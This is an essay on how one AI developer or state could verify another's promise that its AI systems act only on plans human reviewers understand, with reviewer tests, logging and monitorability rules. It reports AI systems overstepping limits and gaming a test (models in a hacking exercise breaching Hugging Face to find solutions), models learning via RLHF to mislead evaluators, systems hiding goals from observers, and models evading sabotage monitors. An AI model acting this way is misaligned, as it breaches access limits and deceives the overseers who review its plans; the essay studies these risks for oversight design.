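# Verifying that another party's AI systems act only on plans humans understand

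## The promise to be checked and who checks it

A comprehension rule is a promise that AI systems will act only on plans that human reviewers have understood and approved. One AI developer could make this promise to another, or one state to another. Developers now run AI models as agents, which write code, operate computers and work through tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents make choices along the way, and the rule requires reviewers to understand those choices before they take effect.

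The AI system proposes a plan that sets out a course of action, the reasons for it and the expected results. Reviewers, chosen by role or qualification under the rule, read the plan and question it. If they understand it well enough to judge it, they approve it or turn it down. The system then carries out only what they approved. An explanation given after the system has acted does not count, because by then nobody can refuse the plan.

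Many organisations already make a person sign off on what software does, but a signature is much easier to get than understanding. If a reviewer relies on the success of the last fifty plans and approves the next one without understanding it, this breaches a rule that requires understanding, even if the new plan also works.

### An understood plan and an opaque one

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to run its ordering. On a Wednesday the system proposes to send three seaside shops 30% more ice cream than usual. The forecast for the weekend is 31 degrees, those shops sold out by Saturday noon on the last two hot weekends, and their freezers can hold whatever is left over. The manager who reviews the plan understands it, because she can check the forecast and the sales figures, and she can say what would make the plan a mistake (rain) and what she would do then.

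A week later the system proposes to drop one brand of batteries from eleven shops, move four depots' bread deliveries from Tuesday to Monday, and add two pence to the price of milk in the north. It predicts a 1.5% rise in quarterly profit. Its only stated reason is that this combination scored highest of the several million it simulated. Each step is clear, but the manager cannot say why the steps belong together, what would make them fail, or which one to reverse if profits fell. This is an opaque plan, meaning that the reviewers named in the rule do not understand it well enough to judge it.

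The plan may also be excellent, and the chain may lose money by rejecting it, which is why somebody might quietly break the rule. Whether the plan is opaque also depends on the time and information a person has to study it. An analyst with a free week and the simulation's inputs might work out the link between milk and batteries, and the plan would no longer be opaque to her.

### Reasoning that people can read and reasoning that they cannot

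Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A verifier would want to read it, since it may contain reasons that the plan leaves out. In a 2025 paper, 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere urged developers to study chains of thought as a safety tool. They warned that there is "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist", as reported in NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users* (2026).

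The developer decides how much of a model's reasoning an outsider sees. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, compares what the big vendors show their customers. Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, a choice OpenAI made on safety grounds. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console but passes only a cryptographically signed token to software that calls the model. A verifier that wanted more access than customers get would have to negotiate for it.

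A model can also reason in its internal numerical states without writing the reasoning as text, which is called latent reasoning or, by some researchers, neuralese. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) describes a model that plans in latent states and a separate decoder that can turn those states into sentences. The paper's ethics statement cautions that fluent readouts can be wrong or can misdescribe the computation behind an answer, and that nobody has yet verified their usefulness for auditing. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the chain of thought a valuable tool for overseeing models at present, but expects that some changes in model design could make it much less valuable.

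A manager can see that the ice cream order makes sense without understanding the system's reasons for it. Suppose the system chose the order because it had learned that managers approve anything with a weather forecast attached. The manager would then have understood a different plan from the one the system is following. One could argue that this doesn't matter if the order makes sense anyway, and for ice cream it is harmless. It might not be harmless for a plan to change how a company trains its next model.

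### Why a rival would want proof

The company or state that made the promise is the checked party. The verifier may be the rival that received the promise, a regulator, or a neutral body that both sides accept. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls the two roles Prover and Verifier. Harack compares a parent checking that a child is brushing its teeth, which the parent can usually see, with arms control, where a nuclear-armed state may keep its activities secret and disguise them. Harack puts AI nearer to arms control.

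A rule that AI systems act only on plans humans understand is probably harder to verify than most AI rules, because a breach may leave no outward sign. A company would launch the same product whether or not anyone understood the plan behind it.

Meanwhile, a party that keeps its promise can fall behind one that doesn't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Companies are in a similar position. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. At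 the end of November, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost.

If one party breaks this rule, the honest party's reviewers spend hours on each plan while the cheating party's systems act at once. The cheating party can also use every plan that works for reasons no person can follow, and if AI systems keep improving, there will be more of those plans each year. So the reward for cheating grows over the life of the agreement, and an unverified promise, even a sincere one, is worth less as time passes.

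The promise would also have to cover internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the system is ever released. Some of the most consequential actions happen there. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised by The Decoder, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software, reached a machine with internet access and then breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, after inferring that it might hold solutions to the exercises. A rule that covered only customers' use of AI models would not have applied to these tests.

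### Why understanding is harder to check than computing power

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with computing power, which is a sensible place to start because chips are physical objects and data centres occupy buildings and draw electricity. Baker and colleagues consider only large uses, in which thousands of AI chips run for months. They split the verifier's job into checking that the uses a party declares follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. For the second check, the verifier can estimate from power meters how much computing a data centre did, compare that with the total declared work, and ask about any gap.

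Baker and colleagues expect that parties could evade the checks that rely on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Even under worst-case assumptions about both the technology and the politics, they judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to install special-purpose hardware there and build a data centre that both sides oversee.

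Understanding can't be added up the way chips or power use can. A plan is understood only by particular people at a particular time, so that understanding may be lost when a reviewer is replaced and may no longer apply once the plan is revised. The chips do the same arithmetic, and the power meter shows the same reading, whether the reviewer studied the plan, skimmed it or did not read it.

The two sorts of rule also have opposite weaknesses. A rule such as "no model trained with more than a given number of operations" is measurable, but, as Baker and colleagues point out, someone must still show separately that following it reduces the danger. The comprehension rule states its purpose, that people should know what their machines are about to do, but leaves the verifier with nothing obvious to measure. By counting related things such as plans, reviewers and hours, the verifier can show that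 a promise is impossible to keep, but not that anyone has kept it.

### The nearest existing commitments

As of early December 2026, no company or state appears to have promised another that its AI systems will act only on plans that people understand, let alone agreed to let the other check. Some voluntary commitments and proposals use fairly similar language.

The firmest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. The signatories accept four layers of control, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model's aims match its developer's), an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor,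 and an independent committee of the board. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies and officials agreed on 3 December that each company would have its internal team and auditor by the end of the year and aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. As reported, none of the four layers requires anyone to understand a plan before a system acts on it, so an auditor could find every control working even if the company's reviewers did not understand the plans they approved.

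On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to how capable their models become, and not cross them until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches some concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example, a successor to the monitors that now read models' chains of thought, and found no other developer that had agreed. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal does not define the milestone or settle how to measure it or who would verify it. Because the proposal concerns how well researchers understand AI behaviour in general, a company could pass the milestone and still let its systems act on plans that no reviewer had read.

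A week later, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, thresholds that pace development as a whole, and embedded evaluators. These evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with some of an employee's access. Other 2026 proposals address opaque model designs directly. Redwood Research wants companies to publish their policies on such designs, and a forum post, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, suggests that labs start with a joint statement.

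*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an earlier essay in which Amodei ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the easiest. Testing models before release was harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI was harder still. He did not rank a rule that AI systems act only on plans humans understand. Such a rule would probably be among the harder ones, because it applies to every consequential plan, whereas a test before release happens once per model.

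### Developer A and rival B

In a hypothetical case, two rival AI developers, A and B, have promised each other to follow a comprehension rule. A declares that its AI systems propose 2,000 consequential plans a week and that 50 full-time reviewers judge them, and B wants proof.

Before asking A for anything, B can calculate that A's figures come to 40 plans a week for each reviewer. That allows one hour per plan if each plan gets one reviewer and reviewers spend their whole 40-hour week reviewing. If the rule calls for two reviewers per plan, each has only 30 minutes. Whether that is enough depends on the plans. An hour is plenty for an ice cream order but probably far too little for a redesign of A's training methods. At this stage, B must also take both figures on trust. A decides which plans count as "consequential", so it could lower the count by setting the bar high or by bundling ten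 plans into one.

A worries that a competitor could learn from its plans what it is going to do next and why, whereas a count of its chips would reveal only how big it is. B will want to keep some of its tests secret because, as Harack observes of verification generally, a party that knows the tests in advance can prepare to pass them while defeating their purpose.

B's tasks, in the order in which it would have to take them up, are these:

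1. Agree with A on a wording under which both sides could recognise a breach, including what makes a plan consequential and who counts as a reviewer.
2. Test whether the 50 reviewers understood the plans that they approved.
3. Check A's decision records, the stored accounts of each plan, its review, its approval and the actions that followed. A may have written some of them afterwards or left some out.
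4. Check that the reasoning in those records is the reasoning that A's systems used.
5. Interview A's reviewers and engineers, and protect anyone who reports a breach.
6. Audit how A uses AI systems inside its own organisation.
7. Find ways to do all of this without carrying off A's secrets.
8. Look for undeclared use, meaning AI activity that A has kept out of its declarations and records and so out of the 2,000.
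9. Decide how much confidence the results justify when B puts them together.

B searches for undeclared use late because it can't notice that something is missing until it knows what A's ordinary plans, records and staffing look like.

A might also refuse at any point by saying that a request goes too far. Baker and colleagues take an answer from nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a state that won't cooperate has broken the rules. An agreement can make refusal itself a violation. That works only if A and B agree beforehand which requests A must grant. Otherwise B can manufacture a violation by asking for something no competitor would hand over.

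## Writing a rule whose breach can be recognised

Suppose B's inspector spends an afternoon reading one of A's approved plans, cannot see why it should work, and reports a breach. A replies that its own reviewer understood the plan, that the inspector is not an expert in the field, and that she never asked for the simulation files. They cannot settle the dispute because the word "understood" does not specify who must understand the plan, in how much time, with what help, or how well. Neither party can show that the other has broken the rule until they agree on all four.

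### Understood by whom, and well enough for what

The philosopher Paul Humphreys addressed a similar problem with computer simulations, whose results scientists use without being able to follow the whole calculation. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to accept its result. The battery plan was opaque to the manager, though perhaps not to an analyst with a week to study it. An agreement that bans "opaque plans" is therefore unclear about which plans it bans unless it names the people and the time.

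Humphreys's standard is too strict to copy into a rule, though. The manager who approved the ice cream order does not know how the meteorologists arrived at 31 degrees, and if she had to know every relevant element, no plan would pass. Her job as reviewer is to judge the plan, so a workable rule would require only that she can say what the plan will change, why its parts belong together, what would make it fail and what she would do if it did.

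Researchers in AI planning, who write programs that choose sequences of actions, define understandable plans in a similar way. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, start from the picture that a human observer has of a robot: what it can do, what its actions cost and what it is trying to achieve. They call a plan explicable if it comes close to one that the observer expected. In simplified notation, the explicability of a plan π is

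E(π) ∝ max [−D(π, π′)]

where π′ ranges over the plans the observer expects and D is the distance between two plans, so the nearest expected plan sets the score. In one of their illustrations a robot takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour baffling, and telling her about the arm is enough to make it explicable.

A plan can be explicable even if the observer cannot predict how it will continue. If several routes to the goal are equally short, the observer would accept any of them but cannot guess which one the robot will take. Predictability is more useful to an inspector, because she can test it by showing a reviewer the first half of a plan and asking for the rest.

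Explicability is also a flawed standard because it favours plans that look familiar. A system that has learned what its reviewers expect can offer them such plans even when others would serve its purpose better. In a chapter on this danger, Sreedharan and colleagues show that the same model of an observer's beliefs that helps a system explain itself also helps it hide its goals or lie. They compare good explanation to a physician describing a diagnosis in more technical terms to a colleague than to a patient. Both accounts can be honest, but a rule that requires only that the listener be satisfied would also allow a dishonest account that reassures the listener.

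Making plans easier to understand can also make them less efficient. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, score a plan by how easily an observer, using her own model of the robot, could pick out the robot's true goal from a list of candidates. On standard planning problems, raising that score generally meant giving up some efficiency, and how much the score could rise varied with the kind of problem. They note that a task's constraints may sometimes rule out any plan that is clear enough. A company bound by a comprehension rule would then have to drop the task or break the rule.

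A and B can work out in advance how a time allowance would affect staffing and the number of plans. A's declared figures leave one hour of one reviewer's time for each plan. If the rule guarantees four hours, A needs 200 reviewers instead of 50, or has to cut its plans from 2,000 a week to 500. Each side will want a short allowance for its own plans and a long one for the other's, but because the promise is mutual, they have some reason to compromise.

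Whether reviewers may use AI help is harder to settle. A reviewer who asks an AI system to explain a plan may understand the explanation but not the plan, particularly if the same model wrote both. But banning such help would reduce the range of plans that people can understand, and A could fairly object that a realistic reviewer is an analyst with good tools. One compromise would let reviewers use any tool that B's inspector may also use on the same plan. The inspector could then ask the tool her own questions and compare the answers.

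### A correct plan may still be an opaque one

A mathematical proof can be correct even if nobody understands it. By August 2026 OpenAI had published AI-generated mathematical results, each with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), the company took responsibility for the results' correctness but declined to claim human authorship of proofs generated entirely by an AI system. Mathematicians may well have studied these proofs, but the Lean checker would accept them even if nobody had read them.

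A theorem may need only a certificate that the Lean checker can verify. A business plan can't be checked this way, because it rests on guesses about how customers, rivals and machines will behave, and nobody knows whether those guesses were right until the money is spent. A plan that people understand can also fail, as the ice cream order would if it rained. The agreement should therefore say that a plan's success is no defence against a charge of breach and that its failure is no evidence of one.

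For AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) separate auditability from legibility in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. It is legible if its planning, its choice of tools and its intermediate reasoning appear in terms that the people concerned can follow. A Lean certificate is about as auditable as anything can be, and it need not be legible to anyone. (Planning researchers use "legible" more narrowly, for behaviour that gives away a robot's goal or model, so an agreement that uses the word should define it.)

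People who draft agreements may come to favour auditability, because both sides can easily see when a log entry is missing. Existing law makes this easy: Bengio and colleagues find regulators in several jurisdictions converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs, and Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. The Act also addresses legibility, in Article 86, which gives affected people a right to a meaningful explanation of the main elements of a decision. But "meaningful", like "understood", leaves open to whom, after how long, and for what purpose.

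### Four ways to word the promise

*The named reviewers must pass a test on a plan before the system may act on it.* B could observe who sat the test, the questions, the answers and the marks. This wording comes closest to the rule's purpose because the test gives some evidence of whether the reviewers understand the plan. A could still get reviewers through without that understanding by setting easy questions, drilling them on the answers, or coaching them on an account of the plan that leaves out the difficult part. B should therefore have a say in who writes the test.

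*Qualified reviewers must read, question and sign every plan.* B could observe nearly everything under this rule: rosters, times, written questions, rejections and signatures. Companies already sell software that works this way. Bengio and colleagues cite LangChain's tools, which let a person approve, edit or reject each step an agent proposes, and Amazon's, which can hand control back to a person to change the details before anything happens. They also report that Perplexity and Anthropic both told US standards officials that approval fatigue is a core weakness, because people who see many requests for confirmation get used to them and approve without looking. A could therefore have every signature in place but no reviewer who understood the plans, even if nobody at A meant to cheat.

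*The design of the model must keep its reasoning in text.* A standard language model processes its input through a stack of layers. As *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* explains, later layers can send information back to earlier ones only through tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through text. B could check whether a design removes this limit by examining it directly or by measuring its opaque serial depth, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines as the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

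The rule then needs a numerical limit, and A can build right up to it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets the threshold for neuralese at 10,000 heavy serial operations (matrix multiplications, for instance) without a text bottleneck, rejecting a threshold of 100,000. It estimates that today's reasoning models perform up to 500 in a forward pass. If A and B adopted the 10,000 threshold, A could build a model that reasons without text for 20 times as long as today's and still comply. The definition also allows the text to be unfaithful, so people may be able to read it even though it doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer.

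Such a dispute may already have begun. *What is neuralese?*, an opinion post, discusses a leak to The Information about Astra, then a forthcoming OpenAI model. According to the leak, Astra appears to reuse some of its internal layers in a loop but still needs a written chain of thought to reason well. The post reports OpenAI's reply that the model takes few steps before producing readable text, so monitoring suffers little. The writer objects that outsiders have no direct evidence of the number of steps, and that it may be a setting OpenAI could raise. Some researchers worry that a series of such changes, each arguably within past commitments, could together undo those commitments entirely.

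Even a strict rule on design applies to models rather than to the plans they propose. A model that writes out every thought could still have proposed the battery plan and given "this combination scored highest" as its reason, which people could read without understanding why the plan would work.

*A monitor must reliably catch bad behaviour.* AI safety researchers argued over a similar wording on a web forum in 2026. Under the original proposal, labs would agree to use a model internally only if it still failed at sophisticated sabotage when testers had done their best to help it succeed. In such a test, the model does an ordinary job while trying to complete a harmful side task without being caught by a monitor of similar ability. The monitor may use any technique for reading the model's internal states that the lab uses in practice. B could observe how often the model completed the side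 task undetected.

The proposal is appealing because people on both sides of the debate about latent reasoning could accept it. If better tools for reading a model's internals make up for the loss of written reasoning, the test should show it. A lab that failed the test could improve its monitor or undo the change that weakened it.

One respondent accepted the test but also wanted a rule on design. By the time anyone can run the test, the lab has paid for the model and wants to use it, so its staff will argue over whether the testers tried too hard and whether the improved monitor is good enough. Returning to the old design and retraining is enormously expensive, so the respondent expected labs to settle for partial fixes. The respondent added that such tests cover only the misbehaviour somebody thought to test for, whereas written reasoning can reveal things nobody was looking for. The proposal's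 defenders answered that it is easier to get a design withdrawn when there is evidence of harm. The counter-argument was that this evidence may come too late, because a new design might at first only speed up the growth of silent reasoning from one generation of models to the next, and the lab would depend on the design by the time the trend was visible.

The reply seems the better argument for a verifier. B can check a rule on design before A has spent the money, and one participant noted that an architecture with unlimited silent looping has a precise mathematical definition, which B will rarely get for anything else in this field. Testing the monitor could also expose a model that complies on paper but evades oversight. But it would not have stopped the battery plan either, because that plan involves no sabotage and a monitor that looks for sabotage would let it through.

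Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes disclosure rather than a ban. (Monitorability is how far an observer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions.) Companies would publish independently verified reports on the design of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Each company would also publish its criteria for recognising a risky design and the evidence it would need to judge such a design safe. The drawback is that A writes the criteria, but B could still catch A breaking its own policy, for example if a prototype met the criteria and A had no test results showing that it was safe.

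A and B would do best to make the reviewers' test the promise itself, because it is the only wording that concerns understanding, and to add the other wordings as separate duties. The signing procedure gives B records to inspect. The rules on design and monitoring make it more likely that the reasons the reviewers read are the ones the system acted on. B could prove a breach of any of these separate duties without proving what a reviewer understood.

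### What counts as a plan, and as acting on one

A company that wanted the battery plan approved could submit its three parts as separate plans in different weeks, each with a plausible reason: the battery brand sells slowly, Monday deliveries suit the depots, milk prices have been flat for a year. Reviewers would understand each plan, but the combination would take effect without anyone having understood it. Bengio and colleagues quote a warning by OpenAI that incidents with agents can result from "the specific order and combination of tool calls", even when no single step has gone wrong.

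The definition of a plan also has to guard against the opposite trick, bundling plans to lower the count. A proposal is a separate plan if its reason and expected result would still hold after a reviewer had refused everything else. By that test the ice cream order is a separate plan, but the three battery proposals are one plan because the system forecast the 1.5% rise in profit only for the combination. B can apply the test by asking A's system to run the forecast again without the other parts, or by checking whether several proposals came out of the same simulation.

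The rule also covers only AI systems that *act*, which leaves a large gap. A could have a clerk type in the milk price that its system recommends. The price would still go up, but no AI system would have acted. The agreement should therefore cover any plan that an AI system proposed, whoever carries it out.

Taken literally, though, that would forbid people to use forecasts they cannot reproduce, including the weather forecast. A useful test is whether the decision affects what is being forecast. Saturday's temperature will be the same whatever the manager orders, so she can treat the forecast as information about the world, know roughly how often it is wrong and plan for rain. "Profits will rise by 1.5% if you do these three things" is a forecast about the plan, and if she cannot say why it should be true, accepting it amounts to approving an opaque plan. Some cases will fall in between,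 such as a forecast of a rival's prices, since the rival may react to hers. The agreement could treat those as part of the plan, which makes A explain more than strictly necessary but leaves B less to argue about.

Some actions are too small to each need a reviewer. An agent that carries out the ice cream order may look up hundreds of stock records and send dozens of messages. Bengio and colleagues say that people cannot approve every action once agents work through long chains of them. They report four triggers for human approval from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set.

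Three of these would work fairly well for A and B. They can define "high-stakes" as a sum of money, an amount of computing or a list of subjects, such as any change to how A trains its models. B can often tell whether an action was irreversible, and it can recognise unusual behaviour once it has seen enough of A's ordinary plans. Limits set by the user would not work, because the user is A, and A would be choosing its own exemptions.

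Small actions also add up. A chain that sells a million litres of milk a week takes in an extra £20,000 a week by adding two pence to the price of a litre. The agreement should cap the combined effect of unreviewed actions over a period such as a month, and require a reviewed plan for anything beyond the cap.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That is sensible for most businesses but unsuitable for a comprehension rule, because people will stop reading the plans of a system with a year of excellent results. An exemption may therefore depend on the size of an action but never on the system's record.

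### Banning a purpose and counting warheads

One model for wording the whole rule is New START, the arms control treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so a count of 1,551 would clearly have been a breach. The negotiators also had to agree on how to count warheads. A heavy bomber counted as one, although some could carry more than a dozen. A side could therefore have more weapons than the limit suggested and still comply. Both sides knew this and accepted it to get a count they could agree on.

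The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose, because some toxic chemicals also have ordinary uses. Waterworks buy chlorine by the tonne, and chlorine has been dropped on towns in Syria as a weapon. Under the treaty, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as weapons unless the state intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The Convention also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and that inspectors check routinely. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but using it as a weapon is still a breach.

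A comprehension rule needs the same combination of a specific list and a general ban based on purpose. B could inspect A's compliance with a list alone (reviewers, hours, subjects that always need review), but A could work around it. A general ban alone, "no acting on plans that people do not understand", would cover every trick described above, but B would have to prove a state of mind. The condition on types and quantities suggests a way to avoid that problem, because an inspector who finds far more of a chemical than a factory's stated business could use has reason to ask questions without proof of intent.

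The rule could require that the time and staff spent on a plan, and the questions asked about it, be consistent with somebody having understood it. A would have to explain any case where they were not, and a neutral body would need to hear the explanations, since B has an interest in rejecting them all. A would have nothing to explain if a reviewer approved a familiar ice cream order in 12 minutes. If she approved a 200-page redesign of A's training methods in the same time, A would have to explain that, even if she had signed every page.

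## Testing whether reviewers understood what they approved

A reviewer who spends an afternoon on the 200-page redesign may understand no more of it than a colleague who signs after 12 minutes, even though B would have no reason to question the time she took. Her signature shows only that she agreed to the plan on a certain day, so B has to test her to learn whether she understood it.

Software companies offer good evidence of whether people read what they approve, because programmers' approvals leave records. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, and a colleague is supposed to read the change before approving it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal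 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By the end of the study there were 3.1 times as many requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half.

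A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it carefully, and nobody at the company tested what the reviewers knew. The change in reviewing did not show up in the company's results either. Programmers did not reverse a larger share of code changes than before, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found the same trend in public software projects run by AI developers and other large organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much as in early 2024, so an inspector who checked only for signatures would have seen almost no difference. By June 2026, however, reviewers were writing fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and about a third as many on changes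 made with AI.

### How often people catch a flaw

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people recruited online to work with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and carried it out. Three plans were sound and three were flawed. The researchers scored how well people's trust in a plan matched its quality. Average scores ran from 0.75 to 0.97 for the sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones, so people mostly trusted the plans whether or not they were sound. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Their edits improved one flawed plan, which had a grammatical error, and made all three sound plans worse.

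The participants were members of the public who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan. A's reviewers would know their subject and have more at stake. All the flawed plans were for the riskier tasks, so we can't tell how much the risk itself affected the result.

Knowing the subject helps reviewers catch defects, but perhaps not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only the basics. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the advanced group had only seven people.

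Asking these people how confident they were would not have helped much, since they answered 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it, but A's reviewers would soon learn to answer 5.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. The equivalent at A would be a reviewer who approves a plan because the simulation gave it a high score.

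An AI system can also become better at convincing its reviewers without becoming better at its job. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives the clearest early evidence of this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's approval. Human evaluators misjudged 45.7% of the model's programs after this training, up from 31.3% before it, and they accepted more of the wrong ones. Those models are long out of date and the figures would be different now, but the danger remains wherever a developer trains on approval. A's reviewers produce thousands of approvals a week, and if A uses those decisions in training, its system may learn which plans reviewers tend to approve. B should ask A about this before testing any reviewers.

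### One hour a plan, or six minutes

According to A's declared figures, its reviewers have at most an hour for each plan. If A's systems proposed 20,000 plans a week instead of 2,000 and the staff stayed the same, reviewers would have at most six minutes for each. A would need 500 reviewers to give each plan an hour again.

In the Python experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reading catches more defects. Still, even when people missed the defect, they spent about six minutes on a single function.

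Even less than tenfold growth could strain reviewers. If A's plans and reviewers grew as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied, A would have 6,200 plans and 75 reviewers, leaving 29 minutes to review each plan. Reviewers already face this sort of pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), researchers interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads and found that the load could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Some firms have stopped human review altogether. The same paper quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

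Most companies would reduce the review load by sending people only the doubtful cases. The saving depends heavily on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A comprehension rule prevents this saving, because a reviewer must understand every consequential plan, including those that are almost certainly right. A can propose fewer plans, hire more reviewers or let them read less. B could spot the first two in A's declared figures, but would need to test the reviewers to detect the third.

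### Asking what would happen if

One test is to change something in the plan and ask the reviewer to predict the effect. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) proposed defining a model's intelligibility this way, as the degree to which a person can predict how a change to one of its inputs will change its output. They preferred this to asking whether a person can predict the output itself. Their criterion is easier to meet, because someone who can predict the output can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse need not hold.

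B would choose an approved plan, change one input and have the reviewer write down which way the result will move. A's system would then rerun its forecast with the new input. The manager who approved the ice cream order could easily predict the effect of lowering Saturday's forecast temperature from 31 degrees to 22. If B asked what the battery plan would earn with the bread deliveries left on Tuesday, she could only guess.

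The test is fairly easy to score because guessing has a known success rate. If each of the 12 questions has three possible answers (the result rises, falls or hardly changes), a guesser will get about four right, and will get nine or more right less than once in 250 attempts. A harder comparison would be with a colleague who has read only the plan's summary, because some results, such as cold weather reducing ice cream sales, can be predicted without studying the plan. The reviewer should score clearly higher than that colleague.

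A reviewer might still predict a plan's results correctly without knowing why the plan works. Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk. Researchers who checked the data concluded that asthma patients probably did better because doctors treated their lung problems promptly and aggressively. A reviewer who had studied the model could have predicted its output for any asthma patient, but if she didn't know why asthma patients had done better, she might also have approved a plan to send them home.

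The test can also penalize a reviewer who understands the plan. It compares her answers with the system's forecast, which may be wrong. If she disagrees with the forecast because her knowledge of the seaside shops is better than the system's, she would lose marks. B should let her argue for her answer before marking it.

### Asking reviewers to explain the plan unaided

Bodkin and colleagues propose an examination for research staff at AI companies, similar to a doctoral thesis defence. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study its code, results and history without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting on too little notice for anyone to cram. For up to about ninety minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display documents but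 not to compose answers, and they must say if they learned something only after the work was finished. Staff fail if they show a serious gap in their understanding, and the company must then pause any release that depends on the work until they close it.

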